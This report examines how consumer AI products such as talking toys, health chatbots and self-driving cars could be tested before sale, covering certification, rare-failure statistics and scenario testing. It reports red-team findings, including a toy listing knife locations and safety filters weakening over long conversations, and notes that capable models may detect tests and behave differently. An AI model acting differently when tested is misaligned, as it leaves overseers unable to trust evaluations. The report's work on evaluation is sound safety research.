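# Testing AI Products Before Sale: What Would Show That They Can Be Trusted in High-Stakes Consumer Use

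## High-stakes consumer uses of AI and how ordinary products are certified

Pre-market testing means testing a product before its maker sells it or releases it to the public. Makers of kettles, car seats and toys have tested them against written standards for decades. Much of consumer AI has no equally established standards for testing. People now ask chatbots for medical advice and emotional support, ride in cars that drive themselves, give their children toys that talk and let software agents spend their money. It is still unclear what evidence a maker could provide before sale to justify this much reliance.

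The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven talking toys for its 2026 report on toy safety. One of them, the GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed animal with a chatbot inside, gave researchers a ten-point list of places to find knives around the house, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Toys sold in the United States must meet a federal standard that covers such things as small parts, batteries and magnets. The agency that enforces it, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), does not test conversation. Feldman (2026), in *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, a speech to the toy industry, said that the agency is "not a content regulator". He said its powers do not cover psychological harm, or physical harm that is not directly caused by a product's physical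 characteristics or operation. If a child found a knife with the panda's help and was hurt, the injury would probably fall outside those powers too, though a lawyer could argue that talking is part of the panda's operation.

OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported that the Toy Association, which represents manufacturers, answered earlier criticism by pointing out that toys from responsible companies must meet more than 100 federal safety standards and tests. A toy can meet these requirements even if nobody has examined the answers it gives. For now, a retailer is deciding whether such toys are safe enough to sell. On December 3, 2026, Giella reported in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (2026) that Amazon had removed a number of children's chatbot toys, including GoLabs products, according to the advocacy group Fairplay. Amazon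 says that brands selling such toys need its prior approval and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay, which had campaigned for the removal, said it was unclear how the approval would work.

### Which uses are high-stakes

Whether a use is high-stakes depends partly on how severe the harm could be and partly on whether anyone can undo it. If a shopping agent orders the wrong coat, the seller will usually take it back. If a chatbot tells someone with the early signs of a stroke to wait until morning, the delay can cause permanent damage. Doctors call this mistake *under-triage*, which means advising less urgent care than the case needs. A self-driving car can also cause permanent damage, and it can do so in a second or two, which leaves a passenger no time to question what it is doing.

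The risk also depends on who is using the product. Children, and adults in distress, are less likely to notice a bad answer and more likely to act on it. Consumers also often have no professional to catch the product's mistakes. In a hospital that uses AI to read scans, a radiologist can overrule it, but a person alone with a phone has nobody in that role. Medical advice, driving, children's play and emotional support each involve at least two of these risk factors. Letting an agent spend money is less risky, but the harm can still be serious if it sends a large sum to a fraudster.

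These uses are already common. A poll published in March by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 32% of US adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. The figure was 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. KFF (2026) surveyed another 2,480 adults in May, and Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports that 29% use chatbots for this purpose at least monthly, so most of them have done so more than once. Looking up health information is different from acting on it, and most people still have a doctor, but some lack ready access to a professional. PBS reported that a small but significant share of respondents in a Gallup study used AI because medical care was too expensive or too inconvenient to get.

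The best figures on children's use are British. BSI's *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 UK parents, 50% of whom said their child already had an AI toy or learning device. The title slightly overstates this result. The category includes tablets and the children were up to 16 years old, so the share with AI toys alone must be well below half. Of the parents surveyed, 54% said they would be likely to let a child play with an AI toy unsupervised, compared with 51% for playing outside on the street.

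### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust* is how users feel about a product, while *trustworthiness* is what the evidence about the product supports. Users can trust a product too much or too little. They may rely on a chatbot that gives bad advice, or ignore one that would have told them to go to hospital in time.

Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, which draws on the KFF data, reports that 65% of people who use AI for health information gave as a reason that it felt as reliable as a health care provider. This figure measures the impressions of users, few of whom can have compared a chatbot's answers with a doctor's in enough cases to know how reliable it is. A fluent, patient answer feels reliable whether or not it is correct.

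People can use AI heavily without trusting the technology in general. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports Pew Research Center figures from June showing that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, while 16% think AI will benefit society. At least 33% of adults therefore use chatbots without expecting AI to benefit society. In 2025, Pew found that 59% of the public, and 55% of the AI experts it asked, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites those numbers as a sign that something is missing from the market. That is a fair reading, although surveys of confidence or satisfaction cannot show whether a product is safe.

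Papakonstantinou and colleagues use cars to explain what is missing for AI products. Car buyers do not have to take the dealer's word on safety, because they can rely on standards, tests and production certificates, and someone tracks accidents once the cars are on the road. Without such help, buyers cannot tell a careful maker from one that only makes the same claims. They therefore discount every safety claim equally, and the careful maker gets no return on the money it spent on safety. The economist George Akerlof called this a "market for lemons", using used cars as his example. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent certification to solve the problem, and they would have certifiers ask for evidence of benefit as well as of safety. Nobody asks for evidence of benefit from a kettle, because the buyer can see that it boils water. A person who follows a chatbot's advice often cannot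 see whether it was right, so asking for such evidence makes more sense for a chatbot than for an appliance.

Parents want something like this too. In the BSI survey, 91% called a recognised safety mark for AI toys important, and 29% called it essential. BSI, the UK's national standards body, also sells testing, so it has a stake in the answer. A mark would raise trust as soon as it appeared on the box, but whether that trust was justified would depend on the tests behind it.

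### How a kettle gets its certificate

The process starts with a list of hazards. A *hazard* is anything that could cause harm. A kettle has only a few: live parts that can give a shock, boiling water and steam, a heating element that can start a fire if the kettle boils dry, and a cord within a toddler's reach. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Engineers list hazards for the *intended use*, which is the use the maker states, and for *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, such as switching on an empty kettle, which the maker did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour.

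A committee of manufacturers, laboratories, regulators and consumer representatives then writes a *standard* to address the hazards. This is a published document that sets requirements and describes the tests for them. For kettles, the standard is IEC 60335, the international safety standard for household appliances, which has a separate part on appliances that heat liquids. Most of its requirements are limits on things an engineer can measure, such as how much current leaks through the casing or how hot a handle gets.

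A laboratory then takes a sample, in most cases a single kettle, and puts it through the whole series of tests. Staff overfill it, tilt it, apply a high voltage across the insulation, and run it empty to see whether the cut-out works before anything burns. Each test ends in a pass or a fail, and a second competent laboratory should get the same result.

Someone then has to vouch for the outcome. *Conformity assessment* is the general name for any procedure that shows that a product meets stated requirements, and it comes in several strengths:

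- In *self-declaration* the maker itself attests that the product meets the requirements, keeps a file of the evidence, and is liable if the claim is false. The CE mark on a kettle in Europe normally rests on this.
- In *third-party certification* an independent body tests or audits the product and attests that it conforms. The person who takes the final decision must not have carried out the evaluation, and a national accreditation body audits the certifiers in turn.
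- In *type approval*, which European countries use for cars, an authority approves one representative version and the maker may then sell all the copies.

The maker now puts a *mark* on the kettle to show the buyer that this has happened. A mark covers only what the standard covers. BSI notes that the CE and UKCA marks on an AI toy deal with risks such as choking, and that no widely recognised framework yet addresses how the toy's AI behaves.

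Checks continue in the factory, where each kettle gets a short electrical test. A certifier may also visit unannounced, or buy kettles from shops and test them again. Even for ordinary goods, testing before sale is only part of what protects buyers. Once a product is on sale, *post-market surveillance* begins, which means collecting evidence of harm and acting on it. The last resort is a *recall*. CPSC's *ABC Trading Recalls Light-Up Children's Toys* (2026), for example, covers toys sold with button batteries that a child could swallow, in breach of the toy standard. The notice told buyers to stop using the toys and to email a photograph of them in the trash for a refund. Feldman counted a record 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025, and 26 million recalled products.

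### Four assumptions behind the method

Testing a kettle in a laboratory works because the kettle behaves like every other one from the same production line, it stays the same after the test, engineers know its hazards, and people do only a few things with it. Appliance standards seldom need to state these assumptions, but each of them may not hold for an AI product.

Copies of a piece of software are more alike than kettles are, so a representative sample should be easier to find, but a single copy of an AI product can respond differently to the same question. A language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, calculates probabilities for the next word and usually picks one partly at random, then does the same for each word after that. Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025) noted that AI toys typically do not give the same response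 twice. One harmless answer about matches therefore does not show how often a toy will give a harmful one. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that the most capable models also increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so the same unit may behave differently in a laboratory and in a home.

A kettle also stays the same after testing, but an AI product can change. Kumma, an AI teddy bear, went off sale in 2025 and later returned, and the Ars Technica article describes it as behaving differently afterwards. The maker of such a toy can change its software on a server after the toy has been sold, and a certificate for the old version would then describe a product that no longer exists. The UK Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Update on OPSS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research* (2024), a report by outside consultants, calls this *mutability*. It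 also lists opacity and autonomy as traits that set AI products apart. People cannot easily see why the product did something, and it acts without a person approving each step.

The list of hazards is harder to judge. Engineers know how kettles injure people from more than a century of accidents. The familiar dangers of toys are choking, button batteries and strong magnets, and NYPIRG's *Toyland Report 2025* (2025) now includes advice on AI toys alongside them. But laboratories have no agreed test for whether a child will come to prefer a talking bear to other children, which worried 65% of the parents in the BSI survey. Nobody yet knows how often this happens or how much it matters.

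Sceptics reasonably point to the lack of reported injuries to children. Feldman said in February 2026 that the CPSC had found no evidence of real-world injuries from AI in toys. In 2024, consultants for the Office for Product Safety and Standards also found that the potential harms from AI consumer products were greater than the actual ones. They used a distinction made by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, between an *AI incident*, in which an AI system leads to harm, and an *AI hazard*, an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. (This is looser than the engineer's use of "hazard" for a source of harm.) By these definitions, the panda's list of knives is a hazard, and nobody has reported an incident. The sceptics' argument deserves some weight, but less than it first appears to. The CPSC looks for physical injuries, so its data would not show whether a child was lonely or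 frightened, and the consultants' count of incidents came from news stories.

The panda also has a much wider range of uses than a kettle. Engineers can write down nearly everything that people do with a kettle, but a child might ask the panda about dinosaurs, tell it about a bully and ask how to light a match, all in one afternoon. The *usage distribution* is how often each kind of input or situation occurs in real use; for a kettle, boiling water accounts for almost all of it. *Scenario coverage* is the share of relevant situations that the tests include, given a stated way of dividing those situations up. A kettle standard can come close to full coverage with a few dozen tests. For open conversation, even listing the situations requires judgement, and a maker can raise its coverage figure simply by grouping them into broader categories.

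Many products that use AI don't cause these problems. A washing machine that uses AI to choose a cycle still has the hazards of a washing machine, and a laboratory can still test whether the door stays locked. A 2021 study for the Office for Product Safety and Standards concluded that existing product safety rules were applicable and sufficient for many AI consumer products, but that more complex systems strained them. The assumptions behind ordinary certification fail most badly for products whose main function is to talk, give advice or act on their own, and most high-stakes uses involve such products.

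### Testing a model and testing a product

The companies that train large AI models test them before release. A toy maker could use those results, but they cover only the *model*, which is the trained AI. The *product* is the model together with its instructions, guardrails, interface, hardware and users. A *guardrail* is a filter, instruction or training measure meant to stop harmful output.

A kettle maker can save work by buying a thermostat that already has its own certificate, but the finished kettle still has to be boiled dry in the laboratory, because the thermostat may be in the wrong place or the casing may melt before it trips. With AI, the gap between component and product can be much wider. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13. *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026) summarises a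 March 2026 letter in which two US senators cited that warning and asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Mattel and other companies were marketing age-inappropriate AI toys to parents. A model could pass every test that its developer thought suitable for adults and still be a poor component for a children's toy.

Some of the difference between the toy and the model inside it is technical. The toy's microphone may mishear a four-year-old. The toy maker's instructions, which tell the model to play a cheerful friend, may conflict with the developer's training on what to refuse. Daily Voice reported that in PIRG's 2026 tests, the safety filters of two toys became less reliable as conversations went on, which a model test made up of single questions would miss. But a toy maker that restricts its panda to a fixed set of stories may have a product much safer than the model inside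 it.

The rest of the difference comes from the user. Only 46% of the parents in the BSI survey believed that their child could tell an AI from a human, so a child may take a sentence that an adult would ignore as advice from a friend. Papakonstantinou and colleagues distinguish *outputs*, such as benchmark scores and refusal rates in controlled settings, from *outcomes*, the effects on people once a system is in use. Outcomes depend on who uses the system, for what purpose and under whose oversight, none of which is a property of the model.

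According to the Ars Technica article, PIRG has asked toy makers to be more open about which models power their toys and to let outside researchers test the toys before release. Parents who knew the model would know one component of the toy, but only a test of the finished toy could have revealed the list of knives before the panda went on sale.

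## How many tests it takes to show that a failure is rare

PIRG's researchers proved that a talking panda toy could fail when they got it to list places to find knives. A test that finds no failures proves less, and how much it proves depends largely on the number of tests run. If a toy gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of a thousand, a tester who holds a hundred conversations with it will see no problem about nine times in ten.

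### What a clean run proves

Suppose that a product gives a harmful answer with probability p each time, and that the tests are *independent*, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for another. One test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance and look for the value of p that makes a clean run exactly that unlikely:

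(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Any product with a higher rate would fail at least one of the tests more than 95% of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is roughly 3/n once n passes about 30. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. After 100 operations without complications, a surgeon can rule out only complication rates above about 3%.

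In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) collected 960 answers from OpenAI's health tool for consumers and found failures. If all 960 answers had been safe, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 1 − 0.05^(1/960), or about 0.31%.

Even 960 clean answers cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.31%, which could affect many people if the product is widely used. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day. If each of them asked one question and 0.31% of the answers were harmful, about 125,000 people a day would get a harmful answer. This estimate is rough because the 40 million covers all of ChatGPT worldwide, not just the health tool, and includes questions about insurance and bills. It also counts people rather than messages, and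 each person sends several, since OpenAI reports billions of healthcare messages a week. The 0.31% is an upper limit, so the real number of failures could be far lower, or zero.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean independent tests needed | Failures a day at that rate, in 40 million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 400,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 400 |
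| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 40 |

The calculation still works when there is a single failure. With exactly one failure in n tests, the bound is about 4.7/n, so 959 safe answers out of 960 would still put the failure rate below 0.5%. A more serious problem is that a bound for all questions together may not hold for the few that matter most. Only 64 of the 960 answers dealt with clear-cut emergencies. Even if all 64 had been right, the failure rate for emergencies could have been as high as 4.6%.

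### Tests that repeat one another

Even these figures are too favorable, because the 960 answers were not independent. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 variants, varying details such as the patient's race and sex or whether a friend had played down the symptoms. A chatbot that handles an asthma attack correctly for a white man will probably handle it correctly for a Black woman too, so the second answer adds little evidence.

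Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, the *design effect*. If tests come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree), the tester divides the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 16 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 8.5, so 960 tests provide about as much information as 113 independent ones. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.31% to about 2.7%, a rate that would produce more than a million harmful answers a day in the example above.

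The correction is only approximate when there are no failures, and the 0.5 is an assumption, because the correlation can't be measured when every result is the same. But 0.5 is not an extreme guess. The 60 cases were 30 scenarios, each written once with symptoms only and once with examination or laboratory findings added, and 28 of the 33 answers that understated the urgency of an emergency came from a single asthma scenario. If answers within a scenario always agreed, the 960 tests would give only as much information as 30 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures would be nearly 10%.

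A tester with a fixed budget should therefore prefer new scenarios to new variants of old ones, although new scenarios cost more to produce. Three physicians had to judge independently how urgent each of these cases was, whereas a computer can swap "man" for "woman" automatically.

### The same sum for self-driving cars

The classic version of this calculation concerns driving. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. In the United States human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as one test, they solved the zero-failure equation for n:

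n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

C is the desired confidence, and R is the probability of driving a mile without a death. Reaching 95% confidence requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

This is the best case, and it only puts a ceiling on the death rate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars are safer than human drivers, it would take even longer because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is acceptable. Road testing before sale can therefore show that a car's injury rate is low enough, but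 not that its death rate is. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods, and that some uncertainty would remain even with them.

The figure of 275 million miles is also optimistic, because it is calculated as if every mile were an independent test. A thousand miles driven on the same sunny streets are similar to one another, as are the 16 variants of one medical case. The software would also have to stay unchanged throughout the 12.5 years of testing.

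A computer can question a chatbot far faster than anyone can road-test a car, so running 3 million tests is possible. But a person or another program still has to judge every answer, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each question.

### Asking the same question again

A language model picks its words partly at random, so each question has its own probability of getting a bad answer. Asking once shows only whether that one answer was bad. If a question gets a harmful answer 5% of the time, a tester who asks it three times has an 86% chance of seeing no harmful answers, and a tester who asks it 50 times has an 8% chance.

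Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested four models on about 225 questions based on AIR-BENCH, a set of safety tests. With three attempts at each question, 82% of question-model pairs showed no failure. When Broadwater raised the number of attempts to between 20 and 100, failures appeared on questions that had looked safe. For most questions, the estimated failure rate stabilized only after 20 to 50 attempts. Models with similar scores on the short test differed by up to a factor of two on the long one. Failures still occurred with the randomness setting at zero.

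Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, went much further and drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They used five fairly small models that anyone can download. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely word at each step, its answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. In 10,000 attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 18%. This matters for consumer products because a popular one may well get the same question from 10,000 people.

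A tester who asks one question ten thousand times learns nearly everything about how a model answers it, but very little about how it answers other questions. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword requests without trying to make them more effective. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 gave a harmful answer about once in a million attempts. The worst of 25 rewordings, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", produced a harmful answer an estimated 19% of the time. A tester who used only the original wording would have underestimated that rate by a factor of about 200,000.

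### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Drawing 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, and it still misses anything much rarer than one in 10,000. *Importance sampling*, an old statistical method for rare events, gets round this by making the failure common on purpose and then correcting for having done so. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal calculations, which makes it less likely to refuse. They drew k answers from the copy, had a separate AI model judge which were harmful, and calculated:

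estimated failure rate = (1/k) × the sum, over the harmful answers, of (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the copy)

Suppose half of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely than the copy to produce each of them. The original's failure rate is then half of one in 10,000, or one in 20,000. A tester could estimate that rate from a few hundred of the copy's answers, whereas sampling the original directly would take tens of thousands of answers just to see one or two failures.

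In their experiments, the method matched the results of direct sampling with about 5% to 10% as many answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000. An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), tested importance sampling on tiny models and much rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton looked for rare inputs that make a model produce a particular word, and checked their estimates against more than four billion direct samples. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal values, and both did better than plain sampling with the same amount of computation.

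The method needs access to the model's weights, which a toy maker that rents a model over the internet does not have. The model's developer, or a laboratory the developer trusts, would have to run the test. The AI judge also makes mistakes, and when failures are very rare, even a few wrong verdicts can outnumber the real failures. The unsafe copy has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the original has a kind of failure that the copy almost never shows, most runs will miss it and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions, so the savings may not carry over to a long conversation with a child.

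### Forecasting the worst question

A maker can test an AI product on a thousand questions before sale, but users may ask it millions of different ones in the first week. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how bad the worst responses to those questions would be. Most of the team worked at the AI company Anthropic. They used *extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

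The tester first estimates the failure probability p of each test question and converts it into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Let Q(n) be the score that only one question in n exceeds. For many kinds of data, the highest scores fall close to a straight line:

log(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b

The tester finds a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores, then extends it to a larger n. Suppose one question in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On a straight line it shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in n, to 2.25 at 10,000 questions and about 1.7 at 100,000. The maker should expect one question in 100,000 to fail about 2% of the time, even though the worst of the 1,000 test questions failed only about 0.1% of the time.

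When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. An error of a factor of ten could mean that one user in 100 gets a dangerous answer instead of one in 1,000, but a rough warning is more useful than a series of tests that found no failures. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but leaves out every other wording of the same answer. Angell and colleagues instead used their own estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. From 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, they predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well.

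The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase. Going from 1,000 test questions to 40 million users is a 40,000-fold increase, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far out. To stay within the tested range, a maker would need 40,000 questions, each with its own estimated failure probability.

### Using what is already known

So far the only evidence considered has been test results. A maker usually knows more about its product, and *Bayesian* statistics can include that knowledge. The analyst starts with a *prior*, which is how likely each failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results.

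Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, worked through a medical case. An old contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of them. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's rate, and few radiologists would believe a bound that high. A prior, which describes what is believed about the risk before the new results, works like a record of imaginary patients to which the real ones are added. Winkler and colleagues chose a prior worth 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. Its average is the old agent's 0.15%, and it gives a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients without a reaction, that 95% limit fell to 0.11%.

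Most of the improvement on 1.8% came from the prior. Before the first result, the prior already set a limit of 0.75%, which is tighter than the 167 patients alone could have supplied. Using a neutral prior doesn't remove this dependence on the choice of prior. On the same data, priors that statisticians regard as neutral gave limits ranging from 1.8% down to almost zero.

The highest bound is not always the cautious choice either. The newborn daughter of one of the three authors was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three to estimate the rate of false alarms gave her a less than 2% chance of having the disorder. Using a prior based on what experts knew about the test gave a chance of about 5%, so a doctor who relied on the rule of three would have underestimated her risk.

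In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a system safety mailing list, a researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem made a similar case for cars. Engineers take many precautions when building a self-driving car, so the researcher thought it more realistic to ask how much failure-free driving adds to the confidence they already had. The researcher also warned that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after the driving depends heavily on confidence before it. This dependence makes a prior awkward as evidence for a certificate. A maker of AI toys could cite an earlier model's good record, but it would have an incentive to overstate how similar the two toys are. Someone else should approve the prior before seeing the results.

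### A certificate with a number in it

None of these methods can determine what failure rate is low enough. Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that the main gap in AI regulation is that the law requires risk to be acceptable without giving a figure. They propose certifying products in two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of inputs, ε, over which the product must meet it. Then a statistical test puts an upper bound on the product's failure rate, and the product passes if the bound is no higher than δ. They compare δ to a speed limit, which is also set by accepting some accidents in exchange for mobility. They take aviation as their model, where the most critical functions may fail no more than once in a billion hours.

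Their example is a camera system that brakes for pedestrians. The tester takes images that the system labels correctly, makes many slightly altered copies of each, with glare, scratches on the lens or electronic noise, and records the system's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If these confidence values follow a bell curve, the tester can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. The tester then averages the results across images and adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample average can lie from the true one.

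The braking case is an outline, without data, and several of its assumptions look weak:

- The values do not always follow a bell curve. For language models with random typing errors in the input, they frequently do not. Levy and Perl report that the estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of the truth anyway, but that error is more than a million times larger than a limit of one in a billion. They suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the curve fits. The tester would then be changing what the authority was supposed to fix.
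- The sample contains only images that the system already gets right. A pedestrian whom it misses in a perfectly clear picture never enters the calculation.
- The limit applies to an hour of driving, while the test measures failures per altered image. At 30 images a second, an hour contains 108,000 of them, and the outline does not explain how to convert one rate into the other.
- Hoeffding's inequality is very demanding for rare events. To show a rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence, it requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples even if none of them fails. At a million samples a second, that would take about 73,000 years. The plain zero-failure formula needs 4.6 billion.

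A regulator could decide that a health chatbot may underestimate the urgency of no more than one in 10,000 of the emergencies that users describe to it. The maker could then try to show that its product meets this limit with about 30,000 independent test conversations, none of which contains such an error. That would be expensive but not unreasonable for a product with millions of users. Other laboratories could repeat the test and prove the maker wrong, which they cannot do with a promise to manage risk responsibly. Levy and Perl note that no major jurisdiction has yet set such a limit for AI.

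### Different users, different software

Every bound in this section is on an average failure rate, and it holds only for the mix of uses that the tester sampled. For example, a chatbot might fail on 0.01% of ordinary questions and 20% of questions about one rare drug. If the drug comes up in 0.1% of test questions, the overall failure rate in testing is about 0.03%. If it comes up in 1% of real questions, the failure rate in real use is about 0.21%, seven times higher.

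The 960 medical answers did not come from a random sample of what people ask. Clinicians wrote the cases to cover every level of urgency, which helps find weaknesses, but even a perfect score would not have set a valid upper limit on the failure rate among real users. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues likewise require the test questions and the real ones to come from the same source. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test questions from past use or a small trial release, and acknowledge that attackers may change their questions once they learn how a model responds. A company with an older chatbot on the market can use its records, but the first company to put a chatbot in a teddy bear had to guess what children would say to it.

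An update raises a similar problem, except that the product changes while the questions stay the same. Strictly speaking, the new version starts with zero clean tests. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes the best possible conditions for such evidence as "invariance of everything", and software sold with regular updates falls far short of that. Most updates probably do little harm, and a Bayesian could carry over part of the old evidence. But how much to carry over depends on how likely the update is to have broken something, which the old tests can't show.

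The obvious remedy is to run the tests again. Levy and Perl would require this after every material update, and Broadwater suggests doing it automatically whenever a new version comes out. If the maker has used the failed questions to train the new version, a clean result on those questions shows only that the repair worked on them, so the tester needs fresh ones. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. By the definition of a 95% bound, a product whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of a clean run. If a maker tests 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The maker therefore needs to report every attempt, because otherwise the buyer will see only the pass.

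## Choosing the situations to test

Passing every test doesn't show how a product will handle situations the tester left out. A toy that handles thousands of conversations about dinosaurs well may still respond badly to the first child who tells it about a bully. Developers of self-driving cars have worked on this problem longer than makers of chatbots or toys. They can't drive the hundreds of millions of miles it would take to encounter every danger by chance, so they list the dangers and stage them.

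### From a road to a test case

Engineers start with the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the maker intends the car to drive itself. These might be dry motorways by day, or the streets of one city in any weather except snow. The engineers then describe what could happen in that domain at three levels of detail. A *functional scenario* is a description in words, such as "another car cuts in from the next lane". A *logical scenario* gives each quantity a range, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres. A *concrete scenario* fixes every value so that testers can run it.

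The choice of values can decide the result. Suppose the self-driving car is going 10 metres per second faster than the car that cuts in, and its software takes half a second to react. To avoid a collision it has to brake at

a = v² / (2(d − vt))

where v is the difference in speed, d is the gap and t is the reaction time. With a gap of 20 metres this comes to 3.3 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary braking. With a gap of 10 metres it comes to 10, more than most cars can manage even on a dry road. A tester who tried only the wider gaps would pass almost any car. BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* gives the scope of ISO 34505, an international standard for turning scenarios into test cases. Its criteria for judging a case include how often the scenario occurs, how critical it is and how complex it is.

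Functional scenarios can come from many sources. DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), a working document from the French transport ministry, recommends considering the manoeuvres that driving examiners assess and the situations most common in accident records. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, derived about 50 scenarios from a study of what happened just before crashes. The EU's rule for fully automated vehicles lists only about ten as a minimum and requires manufacturers to generate the rest. China has presented the UN with a method that divides driving into 12 core tasks and 398 evaluation criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

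Some scenarios are much easier to mark than others. DGITM separates "binary" traffic rules, such as stopping at a stop sign, from "fuzzy" ones, such as how to merge from a side road, and argues that scenarios are most useful for testing the fuzzy ones. In a merging test, for example, a car could avoid a collision by waiting at the junction forever, but it would still have failed to merge.

DGITM also proposes that the regulator list broad families of scenarios, and that the manufacturer work out the most severe versions its car must handle and justify where it drew the line. This assumes that a car that is safe in the most severe cases will also be safe in milder ones. The assumption is reasonable for brakes but riskier for a neural network, which might react correctly to a car that cuts in sharply but misread one that drifts across slowly. Choosing some test cases at random from the whole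 range, which DGITM mentions as an option, would partly address this problem. Random cases are most needed for *end-to-end* systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from reading the camera images to deciding how to steer. Japan told a UN working group in October 2026 that such systems raise concerns about reproducibility and give little insight into how they reach decisions (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

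### Known dangers and unknown ones

A car can cause harm even when nothing in it is broken. Its camera may work as designed and still fail to detect a pedestrian in low sun. The international standard ISO 21448 covers this kind of harm. It sorts situations into four groups, based on whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely.

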